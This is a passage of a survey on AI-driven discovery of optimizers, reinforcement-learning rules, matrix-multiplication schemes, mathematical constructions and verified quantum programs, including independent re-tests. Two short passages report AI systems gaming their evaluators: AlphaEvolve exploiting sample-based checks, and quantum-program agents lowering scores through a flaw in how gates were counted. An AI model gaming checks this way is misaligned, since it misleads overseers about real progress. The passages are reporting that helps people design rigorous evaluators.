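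$$c_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}$$

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)$$

$$m_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t + \beta_2 m_{t-1}$$

The default values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and λ sets the weight decay. Apart from decay, each step moves every weight by exactly η, up or down. With these values, the current gradient reverses the direction only if it opposes *m* and is more than nine times as large. The stored average changes more slowly than the mixture that sets the step, so Lion keeps a long history of gradients while still emphasizing the latest one.

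The researchers also adjusted the constants. The raw program updated its memory in two steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues rounded these to 0.9 and 1.1, which combine to β₂ = 0.99. The unrounded numbers combine to about 0.997, which makes the memory roughly three times as long. For language tasks, the researchers changed the values again, to 0.95 and 0.98.

Earlier human designs had used the sign of the gradient or of its momentum. Lion's new element is its use of two different averaging constants, which Bello and colleagues' search could not have found because its running averages were fixed ingredients. Using two constants appears to improve accuracy. On a small vision transformer, Lion reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for a version with a single constant and 78.9% for AdamW.

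| Task | Baseline | Reported result for Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer with 87 million weights | AdamW | 77.4% accuracy against 75.5%; with strong data augmentation, 80.8% against 80.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network) | AdamW | 76.5% accuracy against 76.3% |
| Pre-training on Google's JFT-300M image collection | AdamW | Same accuracy for a third to a fifth of the compute |
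| Generating 256 × 256 images | AdamW | Same quality in 2.3 times fewer steps |
| Language model with 731 million weights, text from books | AdamW | Same perplexity about twice as fast |
| Language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights | Adafactor | No difference in perplexity |

The most quoted figure, a fivefold saving in pre-training compute, comes from comparing networks of different sizes. A vision transformer with 305 million weights trained with Lion matched the accuracy of one with 633 million weights trained with AdamW. Some of the saving therefore depends on using a smaller network. AdamW users could also do that, but the smaller network did not reach the same accuracy with AdamW.

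The last row of the table matters most for current AI development. Lion's advantage in perplexity disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained the three larger language models on 300 billion tokens each. They compared it there with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on benchmarks, but the researchers say that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that optimizers differ less on large, high-quality datasets. Lion's advantage grew with the batch size, and they expect none for batches below 64 examples.

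The memory saving is more certain, because it follows from the formula. Lion stores one number per weight where Adam stores two. One vision transformer needed at least 16 chips with AdamW but only 8 with Lion. Training steps were also usually 2–15% faster with Lion. According to Chen and colleagues, Google also uses Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, notes that the abrupt jump between +1 and −1 in a rule made only of signs can keep some models from converging. It also describes a variant that replaces the sign with a smooth curve.

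A later evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found sign-based updates, combined with Adam's scaling. The paper presents the resemblance to Lion as independent support for such updates. The winning rule also puts more weight on recent gradients than Adam does, perhaps because the search's training runs lasted only 500 steps.

### Training a network to act as the optimizer

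The other approach gives up on formulas. A learned optimizer receives gradients and other measurements and puts out the change to each weight. Training it takes two loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains an ordinary network for *N* steps. The outer loop then adjusts the optimizer's own weights, here φ, to lower the loss that the ordinary network ended with:

$$\text{inner: } w_{t+1} = w_t - U_\varphi(g_t, \dots) \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \min_{\varphi}\ L(\varphi) = \ell\big(w_N(\varphi)\big)$$

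In principle, the outer loop can use gradient descent too, by differentiating through all *N* inner steps. The trouble is that each step multiplies the effect of the steps before it. Take the simplest possible case, a single weight with loss ½*w*², trained by plain gradient descent with learning rate α. The gradient is *w*, so each step multiplies the weight by (1 − α), and after *N* steps

$$w_N = (1-\alpha)^N\, w_0$$

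With *w*₀ = 1, a learning rate of 1.99 leaves a weight of about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. Raising the rate by about 1%, to 2.01, makes training diverge, leaving a weight of about 21,000. At that rate, the derivative of the final weight with respect to α exceeds 20 million. In a real network the critical learning rate differs between directions and shifts during training, so the outer loss can have cliffs like this in many places. Its exact gradient at one point is then a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

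Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, avoided the exact gradient by using evolution strategies. The program adds random noise to φ, runs the whole inner training, and sees how the final loss turned out. Averaged over many such trials, the results give the gradient of a smoothed version of the outer loss:

$$\nabla_\varphi\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L(\varphi + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L(\varphi + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

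The noise ε smooths the cliffs, and σ sets how much. The drawback is that every trial requires a complete training run. Earlier methods often used only a segment of the run, which takes less compute but makes it harder to optimize the final loss.

A learned optimizer also has to be fast, since it runs at every step for every weight. VeLO therefore uses a tiny network, with four units per hidden layer, to compute the change to each weight. A larger recurrent network handles each block of weights as a whole and generates the tiny network's own weights from inputs that include the block's average gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed.

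Metz and colleagues trained VeLO on a large variety of automatically generated small tasks: image networks, language models, autoencoders and even other learned optimizers. Training used between 1,000 and 4,000 TPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. *Celo2* (2026), a paper on a later learned optimizer, puts that at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

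The main evaluation covered 83 small tasks, each short enough to run on one chip in under an hour. Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half of the tasks, and more than sixteen times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat a demanding baseline on over 85% of the tasks, a variant of Adam for which the researchers had tried 1,000 combinations of settings. However, these tasks resemble the ones VeLO was trained on, and the headline results are for loss on the training data, which can fall without any improvement on new data.

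Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO fell behind the baselines on networks above about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, despite a batch four times as large. They also found that it deteriorated in runs longer than about 200,000 steps and learned poorly in a reinforcement-learning task with a simulated four-legged robot. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, notes that the user must specify the run's length in advance. VeLO relies on this number to lower the loss sharply just before the end, and continuing a finished run often gives poor results.

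These failures limited VeLO's practical value, because savings would be worth most on long, expensive runs such as training large language models. Three papers from 2026 report progress on scale and run length. Celo2 has a simpler design that normalizes the updates, and it took 4.5 GPU-hours to train. *Celo2* reports that the rule stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW.

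*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train learned optimizers for longer runs, using only four tiny image-classification tasks. The resulting version of Celo2 beat a well-tuned AdamW on every task in the paper. Against Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer that works on whole matrices of weights, it reached a lower loss in one comparison and a higher loss in another. The method guides the learned optimizer during training with the updates of an existing "expert" optimizer, in this case Muon, so part of the credit for these results belongs to Muon's designers.

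*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) makes the most extreme claim about length. Its optimizer was trained on runs of only 160 steps and reportedly still worked on language models over 100,000 steps. All three results are the developers' own, and the largest of these models has far fewer than the 8 billion weights at which VeLO failed.

### Learning an update rule from the experience of many agents

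In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. The update rule has more to settle here than in ordinary training, because there is no correct answer to compare with. Most human-designed rules have the agent predict a value *V*(*s*), the total reward it can expect from a situation *s*. After a step that brings reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, a classic rule called temporal-difference learning corrects the prediction:

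$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. People chose both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* proposed learning both from data. A Google DeepMind team developed the idea much further in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain on their project page, *disco rl*, that each agent outputs its choice of action along with extra predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. A separate neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and supplies the loss that the agent minimizes. The meta-network starts out random, and so does the update rule. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The outer loop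 measures how well they do and adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it do better.

Unlike VeLO, DiscoRL gets its outer gradients by differentiating through the agents' learning. This takes a lot of memory and computation, which the team reduced through measures such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.

The team trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on these games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale that normally puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. The agents started afresh, but the rule had already been fitted to these same games, whereas people designed most of its competitors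 for wider use.

The tests on other environments are therefore better evidence of a general rule. Disco57 transferred without further adjustment to ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and to the 3D tasks of DeepMind Lab. The team then added both to the training set to produce a stronger version, Disco103, and tested the two versions on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues describe the results across their benchmarks as better than or competitive with the state of the art, a weaker claim than the one for Atari. They also report that the rule worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it, and improved as they added more varied environments.

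The extra predictions contained information that human-designed rules do not usually require, such as whether a large reward is coming and how uncertain the agent's future choices will be. It took a separate analysis to find this, because the rule is a network and can't be understood by reading it, as Lion's three lines can. DeepMind has released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can run the fixed rule on their own tasks.

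## Searches whose results can be checked: matrix multiplication, sorting and mathematical constructions

Checking a claim about an architecture or an optimizer takes training runs, and often a lot of compute. Other searches produce results that a reader can check on a laptop. If a program produces a recipe for multiplying two matrices, anyone can find out for certain whether it works by expanding it and comparing it with the definition of the product. The check doesn't depend on how the developer found the recipe or how many attempts failed. Mathematical results need this kind of certainty, and Google Research's *AI as a research partner* gives two ways for an AI method to provide it: a proof that a computer can confirm, or an expert who certifies the result.

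The check establishes only that a result is correct. The result may already be known, a simpler search might have found it, people may have done most of the work, and it may be of no use to anyone. Most of the disputes below are about these points.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the product. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

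$$\begin{aligned}
M_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & M_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
M_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & M_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
M_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & M_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
M_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= M_1+M_4-M_5+M_7 & c_{12} &= M_3+M_5\\
c_{21} &= M_2+M_4 & c_{22} &= M_1-M_2+M_3+M_6
\end{aligned}$$

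For example, *M*₃ + *M*₅ expands to *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, which simplifies to *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, the correct value of *c*₁₂. The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, but it saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take far longer to multiply than to add. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applying it repeatedly to *n*×*n* matrices makes the work grow as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807, instead of *n*³.

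Finding such a scheme amounts to splitting up a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers that records which products of entries belong in which entry of the result:

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{s=1}^{r} u_s \otimes v_s \otimes w_s$$

Each term stands for one multiplication, so a scheme with *r* terms uses *r* multiplications. The smallest possible *r* is the tensor's rank. In each term, the list *u* defines a combination of entries from the first matrix, *v* does the same for the second, and *w* determines where their product goes. For *M*₃, *u* gives *a*₁₁, *v* gives *b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂, and *w* adds the product to *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₂. A scheme is correct if its terms add up to the tensor, which for 4×4 matrices means matching all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers.

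DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2022, treats this as a single-player game. The board starts as the tensor. On each move, the player picks *u*, *v* and *w*, subtracts their product from the board and loses one point. The game ends when only zeros are left. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how many more the game will take, while a tree search looks ahead, as in DeepMind's programs for chess and Go. The search can't cover every possibility, because if each list entry can be any whole number from −2 to 2, the 4×4 game has 5⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³³, choices for every move.

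AlphaTensor's best-known results hold only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47 for 4×4 matrices and from 98 to 96 for 5×5 matrices. For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, it found many new schemes with 49 multiplications, as the mathematics blog cp4space (2022) noted, but none with fewer.

The 5×5 record lasted only days. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer replied with a scheme of 95 multiplications, found without a neural network. Their method starts from a scheme that already works and looks for two multiplications that share a factor. It then rewrites the pair:

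$$a\otimes b\otimes c + a\otimes b'\otimes c' = a\otimes (b+b')\otimes c + a\otimes b'\otimes (c'-c)$$

Both sides are equal, so the scheme stays correct after every "flip". The program makes flips at random, and occasionally two terms become similar enough to merge into one, which saves a multiplication. A later version of this method reduced the count for 5×5 matrices of ordinary numbers to 93 multiplications, which DeepMind's next system matched but did not beat. According to Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, DeepMind conceded that it could not extend AlphaTensor to other problems.

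### Sorting, one instruction at a time

A program that sorts a long list usually splits it into pieces and sorts the smallest ones with a fixed routine for, say, three or five numbers. AlphaDev, presented by Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind in 2023, builds such routines in assembly language, the instructions that a processor carries out. It again treats the task as a one-player game, in which each move adds an instruction and the reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and how short or fast it is.

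AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark. Its routine for five numbers has 42, compared with 46. The three-number routine is shorter because it computes the smallest of *A* and *B*, while the human version computed the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C*. Both give the same answer because an earlier step had already made sure that *B* was no larger than *C*.

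Correctness is easy to settle here too. These routines only compare numbers and move them around, so their behavior depends solely on the order of the inputs. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. A tester can run them all. Speed is harder to establish, because it varies with the processor and the surrounding code. (Google's engineers did put the routines into a widely used C++ library.)

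Other programmers soon improved on the result, including Cassio Neri in a 2023 note titled "Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev". AlphaDev's routines were new and correct, but Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later showed that routines of this kind can be found without any machine learning. They used enumeration, a systematic search through possible programs that discards hopeless ones early, and it took less time.

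### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, from Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind (2023), replaced the game with a language model that writes code. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line, meaning that no three add up to a multiple of three in every coordinate. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. In four dimensions, the problem is the same as finding how many cards from the game Set can lie on the table without containing a valid set, and the answer is 20 out of 81.

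In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of the largest cap set. FunSearch uses a simple human-written program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that sets the priorities. The language model receives earlier high-scoring functions and writes a new one. The program then uses the new function to build a cap set, and the size of the set is the function's score.

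The best function produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so checking the new set means confirming for each of its 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set.

FunSearch's early record was narrow. Davis points out that its developers had applied it to only four problems, and that mathematicians had to do serious work to build a version they could use. The mathematicians then applied that version to two more classes of problems.

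### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, works on whole files of code instead of a single short function, and it runs entirely inside one loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call it a coding agent in *AlphaEvolve*, though Davis objects that it is no more an agent than a desk calculator is.

The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a program that runs, even if it is crude. Comments in the code mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return several scores for each candidate. If the problem is to find large graphs that avoid some pattern, the evaluator might build the graph, check for the pattern, and return the number of edges.

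Each round then has the same steps:

1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the problem description and any background that the user has added, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually as a set of edits that each name a piece of existing code and its replacement.
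4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The system gives candidates easy tests first, and only those that do well move on to harder ones. It can therefore spend up to 100 hours of computation on a single candidate without spending that much on every bad one. A fast Gemini model produces many proposals, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones. The instructions in the prompt can evolve too.

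Selection has to avoid filling the database with near-copies of the current best program. To do this, AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each of several types and another that divides the population into "islands" that develop separately. Scoring programs on several measures also seems to help, even if the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples. Measuring how much selection adds over repeated requests to the same model requires controlled experiments.

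Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language-model samples, while FunSearch used millions. Davis calls this a remarkable improvement and would like to know how they achieved it.

For many problems, the evolving program searches for the answer instead of constructing it directly. It starts from the best construction so far and runs within a time limit of perhaps 1,000 seconds. One call to a language model takes far more computation than one small change to a graph, so it makes sense for the model to write a search program that can try millions of changes without calling the model again. The final construction often comes from a chain of such programs, in which the early ones make large gains and the later ones make small refinements.

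### Forty-eight multiplications

Novikov and colleagues used this approach on matrix multiplication. They began with a standard gradient-based program for decomposing tensors. Fifteen successive mutations gave it a new optimizer, added noise, changed its loss function and altered the ranges for its settings. The evaluator counted the multiplications in the best scheme each program found and how often the program reached that number. It also rounded each coefficient to a whole or half number, so that a scheme had to work exactly.

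The evolved programs improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. A scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications drew the most attention. DeepMind presented it as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method, which uses 49.

*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for the mathematics software Maple, qualifies that claim by pointing out that Shmuel Winograd had a 48-multiplication method in 1968, before Strassen's paper. Winograd's method computes products of entries within a single row or column once and reuses them. For 4×4 matrices, it takes 8 products from the first matrix, 8 from the second and 32 that combine entries from both, for a total of 48. Two years later, Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

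Both methods require that *ab* equals *ba*. This holds for numbers but generally fails for matrices, so the methods can't be applied recursively to blocks the way Strassen's can. Tensor schemes don't have that restriction. Novikov and colleagues mention the older methods in a footnote, and their claim is correct for schemes that can be applied recursively, but wrong as a statement about the fewest multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices of numbers.

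The new scheme's practical value is still doubtful. Applied recursively, it has an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.7925, compared with 2.8074 for Strassen's. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, six rounds would take (48/49)⁶ ≈ 88% as many multiplications as Strassen's. But according to the Maple post, the unoptimized scheme needs 1,264 additions, compared with 318 for an unoptimized version of Strassen's, and the ordinary method is usually faster on real machines because it uses memory better.

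Davis also objected that AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of ordinary ones, so the true count for ordinary matrices could lie anywhere between 50 and 144. That same month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which gives a variant with only rational coefficients. The University of Lille's catalogue lists this variant as the best known. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* now poses 47 multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem.

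A separate line of research concerns how low the exponent of matrix multiplication can go for enormous matrices, even if the algorithms are impractical. Mathematicians call this limit ω. For nearly 40 years, every improvement has come from one family of techniques, which now turn the question into a numerical optimization problem. Any valid solution proves an upper bound on ω, so a better optimizer can lead to a tighter bound.

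Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They attribute roughly 0.000097 of the improvement to their own reformulation, with gradient descent on about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. AlphaEvolve then refined their optimizer and brought the total improvement to 0.000162, so people supplied about 60% of the gain before the automated search began.

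Two months later Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, reached a bound of 2.37115924. He adapted established numerical methods to the structure of the problem, with 212,820 parameters. The paper comes with a checker that works in exact fractions and needs only a standard Python installation. None of these results speeds up any real computation. Even for matrices with a billion rows, going from Dupont and colleagues' bound to Zadeh's changes the leading term by less than 0.04%.

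### Mathematical constructions

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems where the goal is to construct an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

Many improvements were small. A bound on a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets went from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal, non-overlapping spheres so that they all touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592. A reader can confirm this by computing 175,528 distances. Davis notes that the true maximum could be as high as 868. The previous record came from a general study of symmetric arrangements, which he considers more likely to lead to further results.

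Some of the records were soon beaten. One was a bound on how far the number of different differences between members of a set can outgrow the number of different sums. AlphaEvolve raised it from 1.1446 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 whole numbers, and within days Robert Gerbicz had raised it to 1.1730. His set has more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ members, too many to list, and he described it by a formula, so a search that has to write out its candidates would not have found it.

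Davis also complained that DeepMind had published only the 13 successes, with no information on the other problems or on how much human time and computing went into each. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, addressed much of this complaint. It covered 67 problems and reported the failures as well. Fields medalist Terence Tao is one of its four authors. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

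Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one inequality, running a small language model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, costing a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

In a harder task from the same study, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that works for every size of a problem. It found a general construction for three-dimensional Kakeya sets, which are collections of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. These constructions have the same leading terms as the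 known ones and improve only the smaller terms.

Human help measurably improved AlphaEvolve's results. For the related Nikodym sets in two dimensions, it at first found constructions that saved far fewer points than the best known one. When the researchers ran it again and told it only that a better size was possible, it found constructions of that size. In three dimensions, people simplified its surfaces by hand and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert in the problem than with a non-expert. They consider it good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

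A few hours may be enough to start a run, but working out what to ask for can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts working over many months to discover the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in its evaluators. Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, cover infinitely many points, and an evaluator that tests only a sample of them can miss violations elsewhere. How certain a result is therefore depends on its final check, and a fast evaluator that is good enough to guide a search may not be rigorous enough to establish a theorem.

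*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source alternative to DeepMind's AlphaEvolve that matched or beat its published results on five of nine benchmarks.

In 2026 Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta applied AlphaEvolve to Ramsey numbers. R(3, 13), for example, is the smallest group size that guarantees either 3 people who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. A single network of 60 people that contains neither proves that R(3, 13) is at least 61. AlphaEvolve found such a network, which raised the lower bound from 60 to 61, and it raised the lower bounds of four other Ramsey numbers by one each. Most earlier bounds also came from computer searches, but researchers had written a special program for each handful of cases.

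### Quantum programs with proofs

All these searches depend on an evaluator that can run or count something. Most useful quantum programs are too large for ordinary computers to simulate, and the quantum computers that could run them do not exist yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) replaced the test run with a proof. Researchers at Google wrote a specification for each problem in Lean, stating what the program had to compute and how to count the resources it used. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 then had to supply the program, its resource count, and proofs that both were correct.

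For most problems, the quantity to minimize was the number of qubits (the units of quantum memory) multiplied by the number of T gates, which are operations that require a lot of resources on error-corrected machines.

| Problem | Earlier cost | Cost of the agents' program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
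| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolizing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem was a version of Grover search that makes several queries at a time to find marked items in an unsorted list. The agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one item and up to 2.57 for finding all of them. In the simplest settings, they only matched earlier methods.

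The largest number in the table is the least informative about proofs, because most of the reduction came before the agents relied on Lean. Ordinary computers can simulate arcsine programs that use a restricted set of operations, so the agents first searched within that set using fast numerical tests. This search alone reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the baseline, a general construction from 2018. Lifting the restriction and relying on Lean lowered the cost by a further 11%.

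The other baselines are harder to beat. For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues first added recent improvements from other papers, which roughly halved the published estimate of the computing resources needed. Part of the agents' solution also came from earlier human work, which had suggested mixing two ways of encoding numbers. The agents worked out how to do it, and this accounts for over 95% of the saving in T gates per step.

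In the fusion problem, the earlier method allowed for every state the qubits can represent, including physically impossible ones with many electrons at the same point. The agents' program uses the rule that at most two electrons can share a point. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step has 1.42 times as many T gates. It also needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. The specification permitted this shortcut because it required correct results only on physically possible electron states. For the light-sensitive molecule, the researchers also required correct results on impossible states, to match the baseline, so the agents could not use the same shortcut.

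The agents worked in separate teams, which shared verified programs and notes on failed approaches through a wiki and discussed unproven ideas at scheduled conferences. On average across the three scientific problems, ideas from within a team accounted for 61% of the cost reduction, ideas from conferences for 24% and ideas from the wiki for 15%, though Shirobokov and colleagues caution that it is often hard to separate these contributions.

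An outside program checked that no team had altered the specification or added assumptions. This stopped false proofs, but it could not stop agents from exploiting a mistake in the specification. Some agents lowered their scores without improving the circuit by exploiting how the specification counted one type of gate, and the specification had to be changed. Lean can confirm that a program meets its specification with the stated resource use, but people must still judge whether the specification describes the right physics and measures resource use sensibly.

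The code is public, so others can repeat the checks, but Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that Google's announcement mentioned no independent evaluation. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that the team did not demonstrate performance on quantum hardware. The enzyme program, the least demanding of the three scientific programs, still needs 333 qubits and about 1.3 billion T gates, while Shirobokov and colleagues expect early error-corrected machines to manage roughly a million operations.

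## Independent re-tests of architecture search and learned optimizers

Testing a claim that one architecture or optimizer beats another requires training the networks again, because no check like Lean's exists for such claims. The outcome depends on what the second team keeps the same. Ideally, the new method and its rival use the same search space, compute budget, amount of tuning and training recipe (the schedule, data augmentation and other techniques used to train the final network). A difference in any of these could account for the whole performance gap.

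Tuning is especially easy to get wrong. In an invented example, an old optimizer with its default learning rate takes 10,000 steps to reach a loss of 3.0. The developers of a new optimizer try several learning rates and reach the same loss in 5,000 steps, so they report a twofold speed-up. Another team then tries several learning rates for the old optimizer and gets there in 5,500 steps. The claimed speed-up splits into two factors:

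$$\frac{10{,}000}{5{,}000} = \frac{10{,}000}{5{,}500}\times\frac{5{,}500}{5{,}000} \approx 1.82\times 1.10$$

Tuning the old optimizer accounts for a factor of 1.82, and the new optimizer for only 1.10. If each step of the new optimizer takes 10% longer, that 1.10 gain disappears.

### Random search as the rival

Architecture search is a special case of hyperparameter search, where random search is known to be hard to beat. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) therefore tested random search with early stopping on architectures. Its program trains each random design for one pass over the data, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 passes. Stopping bad designs early saved enough compute to try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days. In earlier comparisons, Pham and colleagues had trained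 only one random design, and Liu and colleagues 24.

The second method in their study kept ENAS's shared weights but dropped its controller. It trained the shared weights on random designs, used those weights to score thousands more designs, and picked the best.

| Method | Perplexity on the Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10, best run | Error on CIFAR-10, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% | not given |
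| ENAS, in the DARTS code | 58.6 | 2.91% | not given |
| DARTS, re-run by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.62% | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2.85% | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.71% | 2.85% |

Li and Talwalkar conclude that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both datasets, which slightly overstates their results. On text, random search fell 0.1 short of ENAS's published figure (which other sources give as 55.8), although they could not reproduce that figure with ENAS's released code. On images, their conclusion relies on the best of ten training runs, and the average run was worse than ENAS's published result. Random search also had nine GPU-days, while ENAS's developers had reported a search of about half a day, but the network it found had less than half as many weights as ENAS's. It is safer to conclude that random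 search came close to ENAS and did slightly worse than DARTS.

The variation between repeated searches was about as large as the differences between methods. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search on text with new random seeds, the perplexity worsened from 55.5, the best result of any search in their comparison, to 56.5. Human designs were still competitive. An LSTM, a much older type of recurrent network, reached 56.3 after a program tuned its settings, and another human design reached 54.4, better than every searched cell in the comparison.

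Of 12 papers on new search methods published at major conferences since 2018, none came with everything needed to reproduce its results. All 12 lacked the random seeds, so nobody could have repeated the original searches exactly.

### Comparison with the average design

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline, a random design with no selection. They ran each search method ten times, trained the resulting designs from scratch, and compared them with ten random designs from the same search space. The methods included ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which learns to predict how well a design will perform.

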